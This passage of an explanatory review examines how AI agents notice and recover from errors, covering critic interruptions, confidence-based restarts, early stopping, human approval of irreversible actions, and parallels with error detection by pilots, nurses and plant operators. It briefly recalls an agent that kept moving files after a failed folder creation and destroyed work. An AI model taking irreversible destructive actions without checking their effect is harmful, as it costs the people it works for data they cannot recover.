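| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7 to 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7 to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9 to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3 to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2 to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9 to 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4 to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3 to 16.6% |

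The paper's headline loss of 26 points is MiniMax's result on HotpotQA with the best of the four versions. With the worst version, the loss was 29 points there and 34.5 on GAIA. The smaller drops on GAIA could be chance, since it had only 30 tasks. The only gain distinguishable from chance is Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where the agents almost always failed and the critic had few successful runs to disrupt.

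In all the spoiled attempts that the researchers analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who is in *Scream 2*. It had the answer (Laurie Metcalf), but the critic flagged its first step, so it started a search. The critic flagged that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax attempts that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

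The timing of the interruptions mattered more than the critic's judgement. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. A rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5 reached 53%. A larger critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

Even a perfect critic, one that intervened only on attempts that would have failed, would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. That corresponds to an *r* of 11 to 18%, close to the 20% in the worked example. Running each task twice and always picking the better attempt would have raised success by 6.7 to 11.0 points, but a language model that compared the two answers did hardly better than guessing.

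### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate the failure rate, *r* and *d*, and switching the intervention on only if the failure rate is safely above *d*/(*r* + *d*). The formula is the same as for flagged tasks, but here the failure rate covers all tasks, and *r* and *d* are shares of all failures and all successes.

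In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, the failure rate was 89%, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. The break-even point is then 82%, and the formula gives a gain of

0.89 × 12% − 0.11 × 56% = 4.5 points.

The best version gained 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.8 on the full set of 202 tasks.

The pilot already shows whether success went up, so the formula is more useful for estimating what would happen at a different failure rate, provided *r* and *d* stay the same. According to the paper, they probably don't carry over from question answering to coding, for example.

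Small pilots also measure *d* poorly, because at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes that the intervention could spoil. Some attempts would also switch between success and failure without any intervention, and a second run without the critic would show how many. The success rates in the table above are safer evidence than the paper's counts of rescued and spoiled attempts. For Qwen on HotpotQA and GAIA, the paper's appendix lists 66 rescued attempts and 31 spoiled ones, which would be a net gain, but success fell on both.

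### Restarting after a low final confidence

The alternative is to let the agent finish and then decide whether to try again. In *BrowseConf*, Ou and colleagues had a research agent state its confidence in its final answer. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the agent started again, up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reached the threshold, the method returned the answer with the highest confidence.

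They tried three kinds of restart. The agent began from nothing, or with a summary of the last attempt, or with a list of its rejected answers and an instruction to find a different one. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

| | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese version | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
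| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Restart from nothing | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Restart with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
| Restart with rejected answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Restarting from scratch matched or beat the majority vote with far fewer attempts. Listing the rejected answers helped in three of the four columns but lowered the score by 5 points in the last. DeepSeek's first answer was right about half the time there, so telling it to find a different one probably ruled out correct answers more often.

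The choice of threshold also matters. Ou and colleagues used separate questions to set it at the lowest confidence above which accuracy was at least *k*% better than average. Raising *k* from 5 to 10 improved accuracy much more than raising it from 10 to 20. The second increase mostly made the agent repeat questions it had already answered correctly.

*Last Step Matters* compared restarting with reflecting midway. The reflecting agent used Zhang and colleagues' method from the last section, reconsidering whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The restarting agent used the version with rejected answers, a 90% threshold and up to ten attempts. When the two agents took similar numbers of steps, including reflections and repeated attempts, restarting was more accurate with both models and on all three question sets. Its accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt. The paper shows these results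 only as curves, and the reflecting method might have done better at the 95% threshold that its designers chose for research tasks.

Restarting has several advantages over midway reflection under the break-even formula. Stated confidence predicts failure much better at the end of an attempt than midway, so *p* is higher. A restart also loses fewer correct answers, because the first answer is kept and used unless a later one has higher confidence. Fresh attempts often turn out differently, so trying again could fix many failures. A single attempt by gpt-oss-120b was correct on 34% of the BrowseComp questions, while at least one of ten attempts was correct on 70%. Midway reflection, by contrast, interrupts agents that already change direction on their own.

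### Alarms that only recognise hard tasks

A high *p* is not enough if the alarm responds to the task instead of the attempt. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task with probability *s*, and the alarm flags every attempt at it. Then 1 − *s* of the flagged attempts would fail. A restart that discards the first attempt succeeds with probability *s* whatever happened before, so it rescues a share *s* of the failures and spoils a share 1 − *s* of the successes. The gain is

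(1 − *s*) × *s* − *s* × (1 − *s*) = 0.

If the agent solves 10% of such tasks, the alarm is right nine times in ten and restarting still gains nothing.

Something similar happened with coding agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, where Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop attempts that looked likely to fail and restart them. At the setting they used, it would also stop about a quarter of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent, running on Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6% of the tasks without the monitor and 66.8% with it when each restart began from scratch. It solved 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect the code changes from the interrupted one and keep or discard them. The agent could then reuse good work without rereading the reasoning that had led to it, which probably lowered *d*.

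Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run*, argue that the right response depends on why an attempt is failing. If the task is too hard for most models, the agent should stop or a person should step in. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over. Retrying helps only when the same model usually solves the task. In their data on seven models, 45% of failures were on tasks that none of the seven solved. Their predictors, which read the agent's record, didn't measurably improve on predictions made from the task's difficulty and the model alone. An alarm based on those predictors therefore can't separate these cases.

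Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget and found that stopping attempts early helped only when the monitor's AUROC among attempts at the same task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Allocating the budget by task difficulty worked better than stopping attempts, so a signal that identifies only hard tasks is still useful.

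### Stopping early to save compute

A developer with many tasks and a limited budget may accept a lower success rate if the agent wastes fewer steps. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested two ways to stop early with four open models. One was a line in the prompt that let the agent write "EXIT" when it saw no further progress. The other was a second call to the same model after every step, which read the record and answered yes or no to whether the agent should stop. These are some of the results for the second method, with a limit of 40 steps:

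| Model and environment | Success | Average steps | Successes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ALFWorld | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 40 → 52 |
| Mistral 24B, ALFWorld | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | 22 → 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BabyAI | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 | 15 → 24 |
| Mistral 24B, ScienceWorld | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 | 4 → 3 |

The abstract calls the performance drops minor, which fits the second row but not the last two. In BabyAI, the small Llama model lost more than half of its successes but solved more tasks per step. That suits someone with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but not someone who needs a particular task done. The best way to stop also depended on the model. The "EXIT" line cut Mistral 24B's success on ALFWorld from 58.2% to 31.3%, while the second call barely changed it.

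Stopping an agent early also leaves steps for another model. Lu and colleagues had Llama 70B take over ALFWorld tasks that Mistral 24B had not finished, within a shared 40-step limit. They report an improvement of over 10%, but their task-by-task comparison suggests a smaller one, with seven more tasks solved and two lost out of 134. Llama 70B solved 76% alone, so the handover makes sense mainly when the stronger model is too expensive to use from the start.

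### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting an agent works only if its original situation can be restored. If Gupta's agent had been restarted, it would have found only one file left in the folder. When an agent's action can't be undone, an intervention is useful only if it comes before the action.

The break-even point is also much lower there. Suppose the software asks a person to approve each permanent action. The person lets the good ones through, so *d* is close to zero, and the main cost is the time *c* that each check takes. If a wrong action costs *L* and the person catches a share *r* of them, the check pays when

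*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

If a wrong deletion loses ten hours of work, the person catches half of the wrong deletions, and each check takes one minute, asking saves time on average whenever more than one deletion in 300 is wrong. An alarm far too weak to justify a restart would therefore still justify asking. But the person can only catch a mistake if the request includes something to check. The developer whose agent followed the Windows junctions would have noticed the problem if the request had given the number of files, but not if it had only proposed to "clean up the test copy".

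Under a simple rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent goes to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would spend more than a set limit. Any one of these is enough, so a confident agent still has to ask before deleting files.

Software can also block actions directly, and *JANUS* (2026) presents a guard model that stops unsafe ones before they run. Across four safety tests, it improved protection by an average of 15.9 points over earlier guards, and agents completed 5.1 points more of the harmless tasks. A better guard can therefore catch more bad actions while interfering less with good ones. These tests concern unsafe behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about honest mistakes such as Gupta's.

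### Asking a person midway

People have limited time, so an agent can also ask too often. *Act or Escalate* (2026) frames the choice as the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of a person's labour. If the person always gets it right, the agent should ask when

chance of being wrong > cost of asking / cost of an error.

To apply this rule, the agent needs a sound estimate of its own accuracy. The paper also found that models differ substantially in how readily they hand over decisions, so a threshold tuned for one model may work poorly for another.

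*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask about the right things while they work. Each task contains gaps that the agent discovers only after starting and can't fill by exploring, and it can't pass without resolving all of them. The score combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of gaps that the agent raised, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions and raises four of five gaps has shares of 8% and 80%, and scores

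2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

Training with a reward based on this score moved a model with 32 billion parameters towards asking better-judged questions.

The timing of a question also matters, because an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) mathematically models an agent that lacks a piece of information. The agent can ask for it, carry on with other parts of the task, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. It may therefore do well to ask sooner when it has more independent work left. Once that work is finished, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have failed, which any supervisor can count from the record.

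In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps a running estimate of success and hands over to a stronger one when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, the method worked as the theory predicted when the estimate was well calibrated and failed when it wasn't. The paper leaves open whether current models' token-level signals are calibrated well enough.

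## How pilots and plant operators notice their own errors

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person notices what the agent missed. Pilots, nurses and power-station operators also overlook errors partway through long tasks, and psychologists have studied how people in these jobs notice their mistakes. This research helps distinguish the difficulties of any long task from those specific to language models.

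### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists commonly sort errors by the stage at which something goes wrong. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, illustrate the types with coffee-making:

- A *slip* is a good plan carried out wrongly, such as pouring milk into the machine instead of water.
- A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting that the coffee is ready.
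- A *mistake* is a faulty plan carried out as intended, such as boiling the water before putting it into the machine.

In the billing example, the replacement command that matched no text was a slip. The agent that read a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count made a mistake, because it did what it meant to do with a number it had misunderstood.

People already have the information they need to recognise a slip, because the action conflicts with their own intention, but comparing the two doesn't reveal a mistake, because the action matches the intention. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, it is also often unclear what the ideal plan would have been, so people can overlook a mistake for a long time and still argue about it afterwards.

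### Three routes to noticing an error

The psychologist James Reason argued in *The detection of errors*, a chapter from 1990, that errors are the price people pay for handling difficult information quickly, and that no amount of prevention will remove them all. According to Blavier and colleagues, he distinguished three ways of finding them:

1. People check what they are doing against what they meant to do. A typist can know that a finger hit the wrong key without looking at the screen.
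2. Something in their surroundings stops or cues them. A door stays shut because they are using the wrong key.
3. Somebody else tells them.

Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) developed this scheme from a diary study of nearly 600 errors. She separated noticing that an action is wrong from noticing that its result is wrong. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, gives figures from Sellen's 1990 report on 75 people who wrote down their errors and how they had noticed them. The examples here are partly invented:

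| How the person noticed | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result was wrong | 39.5% | Seeing last year's date on a letter written in January |
| Something brought a forgotten task to mind | 26.2% | Remembering the bread after leaving the shop |
| Another person intervened | 15.6% | A colleague spots the wrong address |
| The action itself seemed wrong | 11.2% | Feeling a finger hit the wrong key |
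| A physical constraint stopped the action | 7.6% | The key doesn't turn |

A diary contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so these shares don't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Among the noticed errors, people detected the error from its results more than three times as often as from the action itself.

In Sellen's account, to notice a wrong result, a person must expect a particular result, be able to perceive the actual one, watch closely enough to see it, and connect the surprise with their own action. Agents in earlier sections failed to meet different conditions. Gupta's agent could have seen the missing folder but didn't look. The agent that used the genome database couldn't see the quality scores because the wrapper had removed them. An agent that reads a fuel level of 20 litres may have no expected value to compare it with.

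Each failure needs a different remedy. Requiring a folder listing would have helped Gupta, but only a better tool could help with the genome database. For the fuel reading, a developer could have the agent write down the range it expects before making the call.

The January date is an example of another kind of check, in which people look for an error they know they tend to make. A developer who has read an agent's past records can do this for the agent, for example by having software confirm that the destination folder exists before every move.

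### How many errors people catch

To learn what share of errors people catch, somebody else has to count them. Studies that did so got very different answers:

| Work | Who counted the errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people using a database | Experimenters, while participants thought aloud | 86% (1,097 of 1,277) |
| 16 people solving two statistics problems | Experimenters, while participants thought aloud | 69% |
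| Airline crews on normal flights | Observers | Half or more |
| Railroad staff talking by radio | Analysts | 5% |
| Nine nurses giving medicines | An observer | None of 93 |

Alexander describes the two laboratory studies, from 1987 and 1984, and the hospital study, from 1962. The airline figure, that up to half of crew errors went undetected, comes from observational work cited in *Error Management Training* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004). Thomas and Petrilli also cite audits that found an average of one to five errors per flight sector, the vast majority without consequences. In these audits, trained observers watch ordinary flights and promise the crews confidentiality so that pilots behave as they normally would.

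The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) found at least one error in 79% of radio exchanges. Staff caught few of these errors, and 45% of the ones they caught were their own, so speakers caught only about 2% of all errors by correcting themselves.

Part of the spread comes from what the observers counted as unnoticed errors. At three airlines, observers recorded 137 cases in which a pilot omitted or delayed a spoken reminder 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that some of these pilots may have chosen to deal with air traffic control first. Counting such choices as unnoticed errors makes crews look less observant than they are, and a judge reading an agent's record can likewise mistake a deliberately skipped check for an unnoticed error.

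Feedback probably explains more. The people in the laboratory could see their results, but the nurses worked from medication cards that nobody checked again against the doctors' original orders. If a patient got worse, the illness could easily explain it. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 errors a year, while staff had filed 36 reports.

Agents in Kraishan's experiment noticed 58.8% of corrupted values, which is well inside this range and so gives little evidence of whether agents are better or worse than people. The human figures also leave out false alarms. Kraishan's agents reported problems with 26.8% of good results, and without a similar figure for pilots or nurses, we can't tell how much a person's suspicion should count as evidence of an error.

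### Whether people catch slips more easily than wrong diagnoses

Blavier and colleagues summarise David Woods's 1984 study of how nuclear control-room operators handled emergencies. The operators easily detected their slips, but it took an outsider with a "new mind" to identify a wrong diagnosis. In the statistics experiment, people likewise caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one.

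The database experiment is less tidy. It separated mistakes made by applying a familiar rule in the wrong place from mistakes made while working out something new. In one condition, the difficulty of the tasks varied between sessions. In the other, the participants looked for a different item in the same database record each time. These are the shares for each kind of error, rounded as in Alexander's tables:

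| Condition | Kind of error | Recognised suddenly | Suspected from an odd result | Found in a routine check | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied difficulty | Slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| | Familiar rule, wrong place | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| | New problem | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Same record | Slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| | Familiar rule, wrong place | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
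| | New problem | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

People missed new-problem mistakes far more often than slips in the second condition, but hardly more often in the first. In both conditions, they tended to recognise slips suddenly and to find new-problem mistakes when a result puzzled them. People can therefore notice a wrong plan if it produces something that looks odd to them.

Alexander's own study used aviation incident reports filed by pilots. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to intervene. Slips were rare, which she attributes to pilots correcting them before they cause anything worth reporting. This is plausible, but the database can't confirm it because it doesn't include unreported slips.

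A 1997 study that Blavier and colleagues also mention as an apparent exception fits the other results quite well. Its observers detected mistakes more easily than slips. An observer doesn't know whether a person making coffee wanted tea, and so can't see the slip, but can judge whether a plan suits the situation. The observers also did better when they were experts and when they watched the error as it happened.

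### Holding on to a wrong assessment

*Plan continuation* means sticking to a plan when the evidence no longer supports it. In one landing accident, a Southwest Airlines crew descended so steeply that automatic warnings sounded in the cockpit. The captain later said he had known he should break off the landing but had become "fixated on the runway". The first officer had known this too but said nothing because he thought the captain was correcting the problem.

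*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by Woods and colleagues, calls the wider pattern *fixation*. A person or team is fixated when they keep an assessment that no longer fits, despite available cues that could have led them to revise it. The first assessment is usually reasonable, given the little they know at that point. The book describes three patterns, and each has a counterpart in an agent's record:

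| Pattern | What people do | A similar case among agents |
|---|---|---|
| "Everything but that" | Jump between ideas without considering the right one | Research agents that switch searches again and again and never find the answer |
| "This and nothing else" | Repeat an action or recheck the same data without success | The household agent that kept picking up and putting down the bowl |
| "Everything is O.K." | Explain away signs of trouble | Gupta's agent, which kept moving files after mkdir failed |

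The behaviour is similar, but that doesn't show that the causes are the same. Gupta's agent may have seen no sign of trouble to explain away.

On some problems, even a careful reasoner will favour the wrong answer at first, because a strong early clue points to it and weaker later clues point to the right one. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and the first clue is nine times as probable under the wrong one. Each later clue is twice as probable under the right one. After three later clues, the odds are still 9 to 8 in favour of the wrong diagnosis. After the fourth, they are 16 to 9 in favour of the right one.

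Someone who still holds the wrong diagnosis after three contrary clues is therefore updating correctly, but someone who holds it after six, when the odds are 64 to 9 against it, is fixated. The book warns against hindsight bias, since a reader who already knows the answer can easily blame the person for ignoring the first clue. The same warning applies to anyone who marks the "decisive error" in a failed agent's record.

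People can also revise their judgments too readily. The book describes a conflict between responding to every new signal and keeping a coherent picture of the situation, since some alarms are false and some changes don't matter. An operator who jumps between problems may solve none of them. The agents in *The Intervention Paradox* had similar trouble when a critic kept interrupting them, and some abandoned answers they already had.

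According to the book, it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. Teams have tried adding a member with a different background, having some members form their view separately, and appointing someone to criticise the group's assessment. Another approach is to give operators clearer displays of what the plant is doing.

Sometimes a team can recover without finding the cause. In one case from the book, a heart-surgery patient's blood pressure fell because he was accidentally receiving a large dose of a drug that lowers it. The anaesthetists didn't work this out, but they chose the right drugs to raise the pressure. They discovered the cause only when they went to hang a new bag beside the one already running. An agent could also switch to another data source without knowing why the first one failed, so a monitor that requires a diagnosis before the next step might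 delay a good recovery.

### Pausing to ask what the operator knows

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. To measure it, researchers pause a simulation without warning, hide the displays, and ask the operator questions whose answers can be checked against the simulation.

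*Behind Human Error* notes that researchers disagree about what the term covers and whether it is a process or a product. The levels are still useful for locating a failure. If the billing agent paused after its tests passed, a developer could ask:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Did the command at step 3 change the file? | No |
| Understanding | Do the passing tests show that the bug is gone? | No, none of them checks a due date |
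| Projecting | Will tomorrow's bills have the right due date? | No |

An agent that gets the first question wrong has overlooked the error message, while one that gets only the second wrong knows what happened but has misjudged the tests. A single confidence score wouldn't distinguish these errors.

The method suits agents better than people in one respect. A question like the first one is a strong hint that something went wrong, and a pilot can't forget it. A developer can ask a copy of the agent, discard the copy, and let the original continue without the hint. Kaddour and colleagues did something similar when they cut off the record at fixed points and gave it to a separate copy, but they asked the copy to estimate the chance of success instead of asking for facts they could check.

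When the pause is used to correct errors, the working agent itself has to receive it, and the hint it gives is intentional. But a question helps only if the answer is in the agent's record or the agent can look it up. Asking about step 3 would direct the agent to an error message already in its record. Asking an agent with four of eight revenue rows whether its data is complete would require it to count the rows at the source.

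### Error signals in the brain and changes of confidence

People can start correcting an error before they have finished making it. In experiments where participants press one of two buttons as fast as they can, the muscle for the wrong button often contracts, too weakly to press it, before the muscle for the right button does. Blavier and colleagues report that participants made ten times as many of these "error sketches" as actual errors, and corrected all of them in time.

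Electrodes on the scalp pick up related signals. The *error-related negativity* appears when people make errors, and researchers first took it for the brain's error detector. By 2005, experiments had also found it after errors that people began but did not complete, and even after some correct responses. It was also smaller when participants were told to favour speed over accuracy. Blavier and colleagues interpret it as low-level monitoring of the action. They consider a later signal, the *error positivity*, a better candidate for error detection because the evidence at that time showed it only after completed errors. People also tend to respond more slowly after an error, although psychologists dispute whether the slower responses are more accurate.

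Some models treat confidence and error detection as one computation. Suppose a person has to say whether faint dots are drifting left or right. The evidence makes "left" 70% likely, so she presses the left button. Her brain continues to process what she saw, and the late evidence is six times as probable if the dots were drifting right as if they were drifting left. The odds of "left" fall from 2.33 to 0.39 and her confidence in it falls to 28%, by the same arithmetic as for the failed core test in the worked example. With only two options, confidence below 50% means she thinks she pressed the wrong button, so in these models she notices her error by updating her confidence.

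On this account, a second look can help when a system has received new evidence since it acted. The person in the example kept receiving evidence after she acted, as does an agent that runs a program or opens a file, but a language model that reviews its answer from memory gets no new evidence.

The account is also limited because knowing that an action is wrong doesn't always reveal the right one. When one of two buttons is wrong, the other is right, but an agent whose confidence drops from 70% to 28% may not know what to do instead. For this reason, Sellen and the psychologist Donald Norman separated detecting an error from identifying it and recovering from it. Kraishan measured noticing and recovery separately, drawing on a similar distinction in research on people who monitor automated systems. In *Outcome Monitors*, a warning didn't help agents unless they also had a list of alternative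 tools.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

People and agents are most clearly alike in that both notice errors well when the result looks wrong and badly when it looks normal. A patient's decline after a medication error could be mistaken for the effect of the illness, just as an agent's shortened revenue table could be mistaken for a complete one. A 1981 simulator study of 36 marine engineers, also described by Alexander, suggests one reason. The engineers made 86 errors, and they sometimes overlooked one because what they saw partly matched what they expected. They tended to finish the task based on the confirming evidence without looking for evidence against it.

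Expecting errors may also help both pilots and agents. Thomas and Petrilli interviewed 14 experienced airline instructors, who listed "expectation of error" among the attitudes that help pilots detect problems. In ToolMaze, a warning about faults helped two strong models. The instructors also thought that pilots should avoid ruminating on an error after finding it. This fits the poor results of agents whose reflection added no evidence. The parallel is only suggestive, because the interviews recorded what instructors believe works and did not measure it.

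*Behind Human Error* reports studies in which nuclear operators following paper procedures failed in two ways. Some kept following the steps after circumstances had changed, and others saw that the steps no longer fitted but adapted them badly. ToolMaze's standard prompt may have caused the first kind of failure in agents. Letting agents stop and report, as the failure-aware prompt did, would address that kind but not necessarily the second.

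### Where the comparison breaks down

Fatigue affects pilots and plant operators but not AI agents, since a model has no body to tire, and the decisive errors in failed Terminal-Bench attempts typically came early. An agent's performance can still decline during a long task if the record of its work outgrows the model's context and software removes the early steps. The agent can recover what it lost by reading a saved note or rereading a file.

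Attention also works differently in people and models. *Behind Human Error* treats it as a limited resource that people must keep shifting, so a pilot who is watching the runway isn't reading the altimeter. Many of the lapses in Alexander's reports followed a distraction or competing demands. A model receives the whole record as input at every step, as long as the record fits in its context window, so when an agent overlooks an error message, the message was usually already in its input. A reminder to look again can still help, as the effect of the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments suggests, but it gives the agent less new information than it gives a pilot who hadn't looked at the gauge.

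Agents usually write down what they intend, so an outside checker can compare the command with the plan and catch a slip that someone watching a person in a kitchen would miss. The written plan isn't always a reliable guide, though. Kraishan cites experiments in which models' written reasoning justified an answer that came from a cue the reasoning didn't mention.

The largest difference concerns the second crew member. Airlines rely on layers of protection, which Alexander lists as the pilot, the other pilot, crews on other aircraft and controllers on the ground. Suppose two checkers each miss half of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 25%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.8, the formula for two dependent steps in the worked example gives

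0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 45%,

so the second checker barely helps. Two copies of one model have the same training and, if they read the same record, the same evidence. Their misses are therefore likely to be highly correlated, although the studies in earlier sections didn't measure this figure directly. The copies that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues had fresh eyes in the sense that they hadn't done the work, and they still ranked good and bad patches little better than chance.

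### What the human research suggests for agents

A useful second checker needs evidence that the first one lacked. In the hospital, checking the medication card against the doctor's order could have caught the error, but checking the card against itself would not have. In Jeffries' experiment, language models likewise rejected false answers only when the search tool showed what was missing. Using a different model as the second checker may make the checkers' errors somewhat less correlated, but giving the same model the raw data is likely to help more in cases like this.

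Physical constraints caught only 7.6% of the errors in Sellen's diary study, but software designers can add as many as they like. A move tool that accepted only an existing folder as its destination would have stopped Gupta's agent at the first file. The silent failure would have become an explicit error, which agents notice far more often. The constraint also works when the agent is fully confident, whereas a reflection prompt triggered by low confidence would never run. It catches only the faults its designer foresaw, so an independent check is still needed.

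The last of these layers is the person who approves an agent's actions. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, weakens this layer. *Behind Human Error* describes how older expert systems made this worse. The program prompted the operator for data and produced a diagnosis, so it controlled the reasoning while the operator remained responsible for the result. Operators could be blamed both for rejecting correct advice and for following wrong advice.

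Someone who has to approve a stream of commands from an agent is in much the same position, and needs evidence from outside the agent's account, such as a count from the file system of the files to be deleted. The first officer's silence also suggests that approval should require an explicit answer, because the captain and the first officer each knew that the landing was going wrong, and neither acted on it.
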